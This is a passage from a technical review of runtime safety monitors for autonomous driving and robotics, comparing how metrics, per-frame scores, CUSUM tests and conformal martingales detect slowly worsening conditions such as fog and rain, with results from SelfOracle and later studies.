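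Some common scores would not show these differences. *MarMot* (2023), which tests monitors on a small rover, counts a recording with an anomaly as a success if the monitor raises an alarm at any point, so all three fog runs would count as successes.

*ReAP* (2026) accounts for timing by dividing the time of the first alarm by the length of the run and averaging over failed runs, with each missed failure counted as one. Lower is better, so the early alarm would beat the timely one, and an alarm on the first frame, before any fog, would get a perfect score of zero. *ReAP* limits this problem by also reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the lead time and counts each missed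 event as zero seconds.

None of these scores would show the crash in the third run, because they only cover events up to the alarm. The monitor worked in that run, and the engineers need to fix the braking. For the second run, they need an earlier alarm, which they might get by lowering the monitor's threshold.

### Why a good ranking can miss the deadline

Many studies summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

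AUROC doesn't measure how early a monitor raises the alarm, because it pools the frames and ignores their order. Suppose a monitor's score crosses the alarm threshold only in the last fifteen seconds before the crash. If the same scores had come in reverse order, the alarm would have sounded at onset, but the AUROC would be the same. AUROC also covers every possible threshold, whereas a car has to use one, and the alarm time can't be measured until that threshold is chosen.

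A high AUROC can even come from elapsed time alone. In the robot-arm experiments, every failed run lasted until the 220-step time limit, so counting steps gave an AUROC of 1.000. One monitor, which measures how long the arm has gone without moving noticeably, scored 0.979. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restricted it to an early part of each run, its score fell to 0.637.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in simulated control tasks. They labelled the later part of each fault-free run as if a fault had begun. Eight of fifteen detectors appeared to detect this nonexistent fault because their scores drifted as the run went on. The researchers' benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), removes this effect by comparing each score with one from a fault-free run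 at the same time step.

The labels matter as much as the metric because they determine whether the score measures fog detection or failure prediction. The alarm at 0:30 is nearly ideal if testers label every frame after onset as positive, but seven minutes early if they label only the frames beyond the competence limit.

Predicting a failure is closer to what the car needs, but the prediction has to come early enough. Xiong and colleagues' monitors predict failures three seconds ahead. At 90 km/h, a car covers 75 metres in that time, which is the stopping distance on a dry road in the earlier example. On ice, the car needs 325 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 13 seconds at 90 km/h, so even a perfect three-second prediction would come ten seconds too late.

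### Strategies that shouldn't win

If the score counted only crashes or rewarded the longest lead time, a car that stops at the start of every run would rank first. Counting false alarms in the clear and mild runs catches this strategy, but it can miss a car that always drives very slowly, because that car may never raise an alarm. The score therefore also has to include speed in clear conditions.

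An alarm on a timer is harder to rule out. Random onset times help, but a timer can still do well if most runs have a similar length. In one of the robot-arm tests, a rule that always stopped the arm at step 168 did better than a real monitor. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured overhead in resets, where one reset is the effort of stopping the arm and starting again. Compared with never intervening, the timer added 0.004 resets per completed task and the monitor added 0.084.

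Beating random alarms isn't enough to show that a monitor works. The researchers inverted one monitor's score, so that it raised the alarm when the original would have stayed quiet, and it still beat random alarms in all four test conditions. Testers should score several baseline strategies like these the same way as the real monitor, including one that never raises an alarm.

That last comparison depends on how often danger occurs. Let $p$ be the share of trips that would end in a crash, $d$ the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents, and $f$ the share of safe trips it interrupts. If preventing a crash is worth $B$ and a needless stop costs $S$, the monitor is worth having when

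$$p\,d\,B > (1-p)\,f\,S.$$

Suppose one trip in a thousand would end in a crash, and the monitor prevents 90% of these crashes but stops the car on 1% of safe trips. It would then cause about 11 needless stops for every crash it prevents. If one in 11 of those stops led to an equally bad crash, the monitor would do as much harm as good. The same monitor would look far better in a test where most runs contain dangerous fog.

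In the robot-arm experiments, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it did more harm than good. That range doesn't apply to cars, because a failed robot-arm run only wasted time.

### Runs without an alarm

Some runs end before the monitor raises an alarm, so their detection delay is unknown. Statisticians call these observations censored. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm in six of ten runs, at 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 minutes after onset. A software fault ends another run at 5.5 minutes, and the remaining three reach the end of the ten-minute ramp with neither an alarm nor a crash.

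The six known delays average 6 minutes, but this leaves out the runs in which the monitor was slowest. Counting the end of the run as the delay, as Mittag and colleagues do in their benchmark, keeps those runs in the average but may still understate the delay. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for survival data, uses each run for as long as it lasts:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{a_i}{n_i}\right)$$

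Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of runs still without an alarm at time $t$, $a_i$ is the number of alarms at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going without an alarm just before $t_i$. In the example, the share falls to 57% at six minutes and 46% at seven, so the median delay is seven minutes.

The method assumes that a run cut short would have continued like the others. That is reasonable when a software fault ends the run, but not when the car crashes before the monitor raises an alarm. Testers should count such a crash as a missed detection and report it alongside the delays.

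### How many runs are enough?

If the alarm comes in time in 18 of 20 runs, the success rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, but twenty drives on the same road with different random seeds may all share one awkward bend. Testers can allow for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random resamples of the data, if they resample whole routes rather than single runs. The choice can change the interval considerably. In the robot-arm tests, which used many variants of ten basic tasks, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimated how much worse one monitor did than the timer, measured in resets. The interval was 0.03 to 0.14 when they resampled single runs and 0.02 to 0.28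 when they resampled whole tasks.

Different random seeds should change the traffic, the sensor noise and the onset time. Testers should also train the controller several times, because two controllers trained on the same data can fail in different places. In a pilot with a single trained controller, Mittag and colleagues found that giving their detector information about the controller's actions raised its AUROC by 0.09. When they used ten controllers per task and compared scores at matching times, the gain was only 0.01. Because they changed both the number of controllers and the way they compared scores, it is unclear how much of the original gain came from relying on one controller. They also fixed the severity of each fault before looking at any detector's results, so they couldn't choose levels that favoured their own detector.

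## Can a score taken at each moment reveal slow change?

The simplest monitors compare the current camera frame or time step with normal driving and raise an alarm when the resulting score crosses a threshold. Fog with 80 metres of visibility therefore gets roughly the same score whether it took ten seconds or ten minutes to form.

Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the fog level at which the score crosses the threshold. On the ten-minute ramp, where visibility falls by a constant percentage, the example controller reaches its competence limit at 103 metres. A monitor whose score crosses the threshold at 150 metres raises the alarm 74 seconds before the controller reaches that limit, and one whose score crosses at 80 metres raises it 52 seconds after. If the fog forms ten times more slowly, the early monitor gives 12 minutes of warning, but with the late one the car drives beyond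 the controller's competence for almost nine minutes before the alarm. On a one-minute ramp, the two alarms would be only 13 seconds apart, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

### How the scores work

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it only on images from normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately. The monitor's score is the average squared difference between the camera image $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$:

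$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\right)^2$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height in pixels, and $C$ is the number of colour channels. Thick fog could make this score unreliable because it hides the fine detail that is hardest to rebuild and leaves smooth grey areas that are easy to rebuild. The error might then stop rising, or even fall, as driving becomes more dangerous.

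An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points. Each network $f_m$ proposes a steering angle for the same image, and the score measures how much the $M$ proposals differ from their average $\bar f$:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Disagreement among the networks suggests that the training data didn't determine what to do in the current situation. But the networks can all make the same mistake. If fog gradually hides the lane markings and every network steers straight ahead, the score stays low even as the car runs off the road at a bend. Robust imitative planning uses disagreement to choose a cautious path instead of raising an alarm.

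A third kind of monitor measures how far the current image is from the training data. It passes the image through a network that recognises objects and compares that network's internal features with those of stored training images. A network that recognises a lorry equally well at noon and at dusk may produce features that barely change as the light fades. The distance would then stay small even if the driving controller, which is a different network, has begun to fail.

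These three image-based scores would all miss ice that looks like a dry road. To detect it, a monitor can use a learned model that predicts the vehicle's next speed and position from the current ones and the latest command. The score is the difference between the prediction and what happens. However, a car travelling at constant speed on a straight road needs little grip, so the prediction errors could stay small for minutes on ice, until the car brakes.

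### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested image-based scores while conditions changed gradually. Their monitor, SelfOracle, first appeared in a 2019 preprint, and later researchers have used it as a baseline.

Stocco and colleagues altered a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company, so that day could turn to night and rain, fog or snow could get heavier during a drive. Rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated particles per second and fog from 100 to 2,000. Light and weather changed in 60-second cycles. The researchers chose that length because the tracks were short and the car drove at no more than 30 mph, and they wanted it to meet each part of a track in both mild and severe conditions.

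Three steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, learned from recordings of people driving in the simulator's normal conditions. Each network then drove two laps of each of three tracks in eight settings: normal conditions, the day-night cycle, rain, fog, snow, and the day-night cycle combined with each type of weather. That made 72 simulations, nine of them in normal conditions.

To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and colleagues assumed that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution. The average squared error then approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities:

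$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, e^{\alpha-1} \exp(-\beta e)$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the errors from normal driving and placed the threshold $\theta$ where the curve leaves a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of normal errors above it:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

$F$ is the cumulative form of the curve. Fitting a curve helps because very high errors are rare in normal driving. If engineers counted them instead, any threshold above the largest recorded error would appear to have a false-alarm rate of zero. For one autoencoder, the fit gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which implies an average error of 0.038. An image would then trigger an alarm when its error exceeded about 0.056 (1.5 times the average) for an $\varepsilon$ of 5%, or about 0.065 (1.7 times the average) for 1%.

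SelfOracle also averages the error over the last few frames, so that one odd image doesn't stop the car. This averaging doesn't accumulate weak evidence over time, as methods such as CUSUM do by adding up small excesses. If the average stays just below the threshold for ten minutes, the monitor never raises an alarm.

Stocco and colleagues scored the monitors on recorded images, which they divided into windows of about three seconds. They counted a misbehaviour, meaning a collision or a departure from the road, as predicted if the monitor raised an alarm in the window that ended 50 frames before it, or roughly four to five seconds at the simulator's 10 to 13 frames per second. The table combines the results for all three steering networks.

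| Score | AUROC | Predicted, $\varepsilon$ = 5% | False alarms in normal runs | False alarms in degraded runs | Predicted, $\varepsilon$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 55.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 59.7% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Distance from training features | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 20.9% |
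| Next-frame prediction (LSTM) | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of windows with no approaching misbehaviour in which the monitor raised an alarm at the 5% threshold. The feature-distance score is Stocco and colleagues' own version of the input check in DeepRoad, an earlier tool for testing driving networks. It reduces each image's features to three numbers and compares them with those of 3,000 stored images. This took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for the autoencoders.

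The network that predicted each frame from the preceding ones had an AUROC of 0.915, ranking dangerous windows above safe ones almost as well as the best autoencoder did. But it detected fewer than one in ten misbehaviours because its scores rarely reached the fitted threshold.

Stocco and colleagues' 2019 preprint pairs the 77% figure with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the preprint's own table gives 4.6% at that threshold. The published version leaves out the 1% claim. With three-second windows, 4.6% would mean about 55 false alarms per hour. At the stricter threshold, the measured rate fell to 0.2%, or two to three false alarms per hour, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the misbehaviours.

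The claim of "up to six seconds" comes from a separate analysis in which Stocco and colleagues moved the scored window further back from the misbehaviour. The monitor's ability to separate dangerous windows from safe ones declined only slightly, even at 60 frames. They found this surprising and warned that the test itself may partly explain it, because the injected conditions worsened smoothly. If fog is already thick six seconds before a crash, a score that measures only fog will be high then too. The analysis doesn't show when the score first crossed the threshold or how thick the fog was at the time.

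The 77% is also a limited guide to how often a warning comes before the first crash, because the simulator moved the car to the next marker on the track after each crash and let it continue. The best autoencoder's score covers 526 misbehaviours, an average of more than eight per degraded run, so many of them may have occurred after the car had already crashed in similar conditions. For a car on a motorway, only the warning before the first crash matters, and the published totals don't count those warnings separately.

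SelfOracle's score depends on the images, not the controller, so it doesn't reflect how well each controller copes with fog. Chauffeur had 121 scored misbehaviours, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. In Chauffeur's degraded runs, 20% of the best autoencoder's alarms came before a misbehaviour, compared with about a third for the other two controllers. The monitor reacted to similar weather, but that weather was less dangerous for Chauffeur.

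### Later tests of these scores

One response to this problem is to take the score from the controller itself. *ThirdEye* (2022) uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the steering network. It computes three scores from these maps, based on their average, their derivative and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing them. It then compares the results with SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator. Of the three, a derivative taken from one frame to the next is the least suited to slow fog, because consecutive maps would be almost identical as the fog thickened.

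*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) uses Bayesian methods to estimate how uncertain a network is about its output. It computes uncertainty scores while a simulated vehicle is driving, on the reasoning that high uncertainty indicates conditions the controller can't handle. Unlike SelfOracle's score, this one can differ between two controllers in the same fog. But when conditions worsen slowly, it helps only if uncertainty rises before the steering fails. The ensemble that confidently steers straight ahead shows how uncertainty could stay low instead.

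SelfOracle did much worse when Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) adapted it to AlpaSim, a newer simulator that rebuilds three-dimensional scenes from recordings of real drives. They trained the autoencoders on 125,969 images from 630 scenes, fitted the gamma threshold on 100 other scenes and averaged the scores over 0.4 seconds. They then tested it on 100 plans from a driving model, nine of which human reviewers had judged unsafe. The simple autoencoder flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The variational autoencoder, which had done best in the Udacity tests, flagged none of the unsafe plans and three of the safe ones.

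This result doesn't contradict the original experiment. Nine unsafe plans is a very small sample, and Yu and colleagues note that their adapted version may perform differently from the original. The danger also had a different cause. In the Udacity tests, the injected weather made the images unfamiliar and the driving worse at the same time. In AlpaSim, the driving model could make a bad plan in an ordinary-looking scene, where an image score has nothing to detect.

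### Errors in predicted motion

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) tests whether a monitor can detect that a car no longer responds as it did in training. In the paper's CARLA scenario, a car approaches an obstacle, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning decides every tenth of a second whether to brake or accelerate. The controller receives the car's speed and a vision network's estimate of the distance to the obstacle.

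A second network $M$ learns to predict the next state $S_t$ from the previous state and action. In familiar conditions its errors should average zero. The monitor collects $T$ errors and tests whether their average $\bar D$ is too far from zero to be chance:

$$D_t = M(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}) - S_t, \qquad \tau = \frac{\bar D}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is the typical size of the random error. Another network estimates it for each state and action, because some situations are harder to predict than others.

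Gardille and Ahmad tested two changes, each of which sometimes caused the car to hit the obstacle. Increasing the car's acceleration by 10% gave an AUROC of 0.82. Switching from clear midday weather to heavy rain at sunset gave 0.93, because the vision network overestimated the distance and the car appeared to move in ways the model didn't predict. The method can therefore detect some visual problems as well as mechanical ones.

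Both changes were abrupt, and the test needed more than 50 steps, or five seconds, to give a reliable result, so it pools a short stretch of driving rather than scoring a single moment. Slow change is harder to detect because, with a constant bias, $\tau$ grows with the size of the bias and with the square root of $T$, so a bias one-tenth as large needs 100 times as many steps. Assuming the bias shrinks in proportion to the change in acceleration, if a 10% change takes five seconds to detect, a 1% change would take more than eight minutes.

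Suppose the car's response drifts by 10% over ten minutes. A five-second window would give clear evidence only near the end. A longer window would gather more evidence but also include earlier steps, when the drift was smaller, diluting the recent change. Gardille and Ahmad's short report includes no test with gradual drift that would show which window length works best.

### Signals from inside current driving models

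Newer driving models turn camera images into a planned path and keep separate internal representations of other road users, the car's own plan and the road layout. Liang and colleagues tested three such models, UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer, to see whether these representations contain signs of an approaching failure. The models drove the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA that covers several towns and types of weather.

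The monitor is a small probe that doesn't alter the driving model. It gives each represented element, such as a nearby car, a risk score $\ell_n$ and combines the $N$ scores with a formula that lies between the average and the maximum:

$$g = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, if one of 20 elements scores 4 and the others score 0, the average is 0.2 but the combined score is 1.3. One dangerous vehicle therefore still stands out among many harmless ones.

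Unlike SelfOracle, the probe learns from recorded failures. Liang and colleagues labelled as dangerous every frame in the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. They trained the probe on 132 routes, tuned it on 44 and tested it on the remaining 44.

They compared it with three other monitors. Temporal consistency measures how much the model's recent plans and commands change. Task-aware risk measures how other possible arrangements of the surrounding traffic would affect the plan. Task-relevant failure detection compares the cost of the plan in the expected scene with its cost in alternative ones. The table gives the share of failures with an alert in the preceding two seconds and the average lead time, counting missed failures as zero.

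| Monitor | DriveTransformer | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation probe | 49.7%, 0.70 s | 72.5%, 1.12 s | 71.3%, 1.23 s |
| Temporal consistency | 50.5%, 0.63 s | 57.3%, 0.77 s | 72.3%, 1.16 s |
| Task-aware risk | 43.1%, 0.53 s | 33.9%, 0.46 s | 73.9%, 0.87 s |
| Task-relevant failure detection | 32.0%, 0.34 s | 48.9%, 0.65 s | 66.7%, 0.85 s |

The probe gave the longest average lead time for every model, but it clearly caught more failures only for UniAD. The thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 5% of safe frames, or up to three minutes per hour of safe driving. Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes. When they instead set the thresholds on the tuning routes and tested the probe on new routes, it caught 50% to 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames.

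The two-second limit is a bigger problem for slow change. An alarm that begins thirty seconds before a crash counts as a false alarm for the first 28 seconds. During training, the probe also learns to keep its score low in that period, even if the fog is already thick enough to make a crash likely. When the evaluation used a three-second limit, the average lead for UniAD rose from 1.12 to 1.71 seconds, partly because earlier alerts now counted.

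Yu and colleagues' own monitor uses a different signal. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA that produces a short written explanation of its intended manoeuvre and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. If the explanation justifies a lane change but the path stays in the lane, something may be wrong.

The comparison requires a reliable explanation. Human reviewers checked 150 explanations and found 50 unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Among the other 100, the path contradicted the explanation in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that were consistent with their explanations.

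To automate the check, Yu and colleagues used language models to judge whether each path matched its explanation. Models given only the path's coordinates often misclassified following a bend as changing lanes, so the researchers also gave them the path's position relative to the lane. With this information, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 consistent pairs. When used to warn of unsafe paths, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe ones but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

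Speed is another difficulty, because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds per check. A faster one, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 consistent pairs. Using a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, Yu and colleagues tried requiring two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. This raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

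On the fog ramp, the explanation and the path could both be wrong but still agree. If fog hides the stopped lorry, the model may explain that the road is clear and plan to continue straight ahead, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Yu and colleagues' tests couldn't show how often this happens as visibility falls, because they used recorded pairs from separate scenes and scored the monitor only on explanations that people had already found reliable.

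### Can warnings over seconds reveal changes over minutes?

A warning shortly before a crash can still be useful on a slow ramp, depending on the fallback. The example car needs three seconds' warning to stop from 90 km/h on a dry road, so SelfOracle's four to five seconds would be enough. With two seconds' warning, the limit used to train the representation probe, the car would still hit the stopped lorry at about 57 km/h. Neither warning is early enough for the car to stop in time on ice.

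These experiments don't show whether a monitor would raise the alarm minutes earlier, when the car could still slow down gently or reach the shoulder. In some cases, an early alarm counts against the monitor. SelfOracle's false alarms rose from 4.6% of windows in normal runs to 11.9% in degraded ones, and Stocco and colleagues attribute the increase to mild conditions that often weren't severe enough to cause a misbehaviour. On the fog ramp, some of those alarms might be useful early warnings, while others would stop the car long before there was any danger. The two-second and three-second labels don't distinguish between them.

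Researchers could test this with the SelfOracle simulator, which Stocco and colleagues made public along with their code and results. They would need to record the fog level at the first alarm in each run, end the run at the first crash, and measure each steering network's failure rate at fixed fog levels. Repeating the runs with fog that thickens over 60 seconds and over ten minutes would show whether the alarm comes at the same fog level in both cases and whether that level is below the controller's competence limit.

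## Does adding up evidence over time catch slow change sooner?

Scores just below a monitor's threshold don't trigger an alarm, but a long run of them is strong evidence of change, because chance alone would also produce low scores. Some monitors use this evidence by keeping a running total across frames.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known method of this kind, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), in 1954. At each step it updates a total $g_t$:

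$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - v - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the current error score, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, $v$ is its average in normal conditions, and $k$ is a small allowance called the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$. In normal conditions a typical step lowers the total by $k$, but the total can't fall below zero, so an hour of good driving doesn't delay the response to a later change.

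To see how quickly the test reacts, ignore noise and let the error rise above $v$ by an extra $r$ at every step after onset. The total stays at zero until this excess reaches $k$, which takes $k/r$ steps. After another $s$ steps the total has grown to about $rs^2/2$, so it reaches $h$ when $s = \sqrt{2h/r}$. The number of steps from onset to alarm, $T$, and the excess error at the alarm are therefore

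$$T \approx \frac{k}{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{r}}, \qquad rT \approx k + \sqrt{2hr}.$$

The table uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, with errors in standard deviations of the normal score. The last column is for a monitor that raises an alarm when a single frame's excess reaches 3.

| Rise per step | CUSUM alarm | Excess error at that alarm | Single-frame alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 steps | 1.50 | 30 steps |
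| 0.01 | 82 steps | 0.82 | 300 steps |
| 0.001 | 600 steps | 0.60 | 3,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 5,316 steps | 0.53 | 30,000 steps |

The slower the change, the later CUSUM raises the alarm, but the milder the conditions are when it does.

The table exaggerates CUSUM's advantage because it leaves out noise. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a single-frame threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once every 740 frames, and this CUSUM gives one about every 940 frames by a standard approximation. At 20 frames per second, both would interrupt the car more than once a minute. To reduce this to one false alarm per hour, the single-frame threshold must rise to about 4.2 and $h$ to about 9.3. For a rise of 0.001 per step, CUSUM would then take at most about 640 steps in a typical run. The single-frame monitor would take about 4,200 steps without noise, but with noise an unusually high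 frame would trigger it by step 1,360 in half of all runs. With noise included, CUSUM is still more than twice as fast, though no longer six times as fast.

Two seconds of sun glare can also cause a false alarm in CUSUM. If the glare raises the error by one standard deviation, each of the 40 frames adds 0.5 to the total, which reaches 20 and triggers an alarm. The same glare would usually not push the error past a single-frame threshold of 4.2.

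### How much change should the monitor tolerate?

As the change gets slower, the excess error at the alarm approaches the slack, $k$, so the slack largely determines how thick the fog is when the alarm sounds. If the error rises evenly by six standard deviations over the ten-minute fog ramp, or 0.0005 per frame, then with a slack of 0.5 and $h = 9.3$ the alarm sounds after about one minute. If visibility falls by a constant percentage each minute, it is still about 725 metres at that point, and the controller won't reach its competence limit for another six and a half minutes.

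With a slack of 3, the alarm comes at about 5:10, when visibility is 209 metres. That is still more than two minutes before the competence limit, where the excess error is 4.5. Engineers can therefore time a CUSUM alarm according to how dangerous conditions are, but they first have to measure the error at which the controller begins to fail.

The slack also determines how large an excess must be for the monitor to detect it reliably. If the fog stops thickening at an excess of 2.5, a monitor with a slack of 3 will probably never raise an alarm, however long the fog lasts. That is the right result if the controller can handle such fog, but a mistake if the error score understates the danger.

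### Betting that nothing has changed

CUSUM's false-alarm rate depends on how errors are distributed in normal driving. Conformal martingales avoid this dependence by comparing ranks. Engineers set aside images from normal driving and score each one for strangeness. The p-value of a new image is the share of these images that are at least as strange. If the new image comes from the same conditions, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but thick fog produces a run of small p-values.

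The monitor then places an imaginary bet on each p-value, with a starting stake of 1. One simple rule multiplies the stake by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. An image with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one with 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with 1 halves it. In normal conditions the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Mathematicians call the stake in a fair game a martingale. For a stake $M_n$ that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, Doob's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches a level $C$:

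$$\Pr\left(\max_n M_n \ge C\right) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

An alarm set to go off at a stake of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so while conditions stay normal. This limit holds however long the car drives, whereas a monitor with a fixed error rate per frame will eventually raise a false alarm.

This guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Consecutive frames from a car are clearly not exchangeable. If the car follows a lorry with an unusual picture on its back, and each frame has a p-value of 0.05, the stake passes 100 after six frames, or 0.3 seconds.

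Long stretches of normal driving also shrink the typical stake. The average multiplier is 1 only because occasional large wins balance many small losses. After 1,000 normal frames, it would take about 120 frames with a p-value of 0.01 to bring a typical stake back to 1, whereas a monitor starting afresh would need only three such frames to reach 100. Mixing many betting rules reduces this shrinkage. Resetting the stake, as CUSUM does with its total, removes most of it, but then the 1% limit no longer covers the whole drive.

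### Guessing which image is newer

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a neural network to predict which of two images is more recent. If conditions haven't changed, even an excellent network will be right only half the time. The monitor pairs each new image with a random one from a stored set that the network has never trained on. After each prediction, the monitor adds the new image to the network's training data and updates the network before the next image arrives. This lets the network learn to recognise kinds of change it had never seen before.

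After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were correct, the stake is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

A correct guess multiplies the stake by 1.46, and a wrong one by 0.54. The stake therefore needs at least 13 correct guesses to reach 100. It tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a change that lifts its accuracy to 55% could easily go unnoticed.

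Luo and colleagues tested the method in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway at different times of day. They took one random image from each of 1,000 taxi runs. Images from the 639 runs between 8am and 5pm served as the reference, and the monitor received images from the evening runs in time order. They compared the method with two conformal martingales that score an image by its distance from the nearest stored image. One measures distance between the images themselves, and the other between features from a pretrained network.

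| Method | Average number of runs before the alert | Missed changes in 100 trials | Average time of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12pm |
| Martingale on image features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30pm |
| Martingale on whole images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25pm |

A vision controller trained on morning images consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20pm. Recency prediction gave 68 minutes' warning and the feature-based martingale gave 50, while the remaining method was more than an hour late. The paper's claim of "up to 11x" faster detection compares recency prediction with the weakest method. Recency prediction was 2.6 times as fast as the feature-based martingale.

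In 300 trials without any change, recency prediction raised two false alerts, which is consistent with the 1% limit. But it isn't always the fastest method. On a standard set of small photographs, it took 313 images to detect JPEG compression, while the feature-based martingale took 117.

The method also worked on a physical robot that floats on a smooth table and docks with a visual target. Luo and colleagues added a white strip to the target after each attempt. Recency prediction raised an alert at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither martingale raised an alert before the failure.

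These experiments show that a monitor can detect a slow change before it causes a failure, but the change took place across many separate runs. Luo and colleagues used one image per run because images from the same run are too similar to count as independent evidence. They say the method isn't meant to trigger a safety response during a run. A single car driving into fog couldn't supply the 13 runs needed. A fleet on the same motorway might supply them if each car contributed one image, and later cars could slow down before entering the fog.

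The alert also shows that the images have changed, not that the controller has become unsafe. At 5:12pm the runway still looked much as it had in the afternoon. Grounding the aircraft then would have wasted about an hour in which the controller could still taxi.

### Rain during an emergency stop

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested adding up evidence within a single drive. In their CARLA simulation, a car going 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A vision network estimates the distance, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning is meant to stop the car one to three metres short of the stopped one.

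The network's training images had rain settings between 0 and 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. In each test, the rain setting $q_t$ followed a ramp with a random start, slope and end:

$$q_t = \begin{cases} q_0 & t < t_0 \\ q_0 + \beta(t-t_0) & t_0 \le t \le t_1 \\ q_0 + \beta(t_1-t_0) & t > t_1 \end{cases}$$

The initial setting $q_0$ was between 0 and 10. The rain began to increase 0.5 to 1.5 seconds into the run, rose by 2 to 10 points per second, and stopped increasing at 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. Of the 200 runs, 92 went above 20. The other 108 are useful controls because the rain in them also increased but stayed within the training range. In one run that went above 20, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front.

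Cai and Koutsoukos built two monitors. One uses a variational autoencoder to make several slightly different reconstructions of each image. It converts their errors into p-values, combines these in a martingale, and feeds the martingale's logarithm into CUSUM. The other uses a network trained to place normal images close together in its feature space. It scores each image by its distance from the centre and calculates a martingale over the most recent frames. In the table, "size" is the number of reconstructions for the first monitor and the number of recent frames for the second. The delay is counted from when the rain setting passes 20.

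| Monitor | Size | False alarms in 108 runs | Missed changes in 92 runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with CUSUM | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames |
| Autoencoder with CUSUM | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 frames |
| Distance from centre | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.9 frames |
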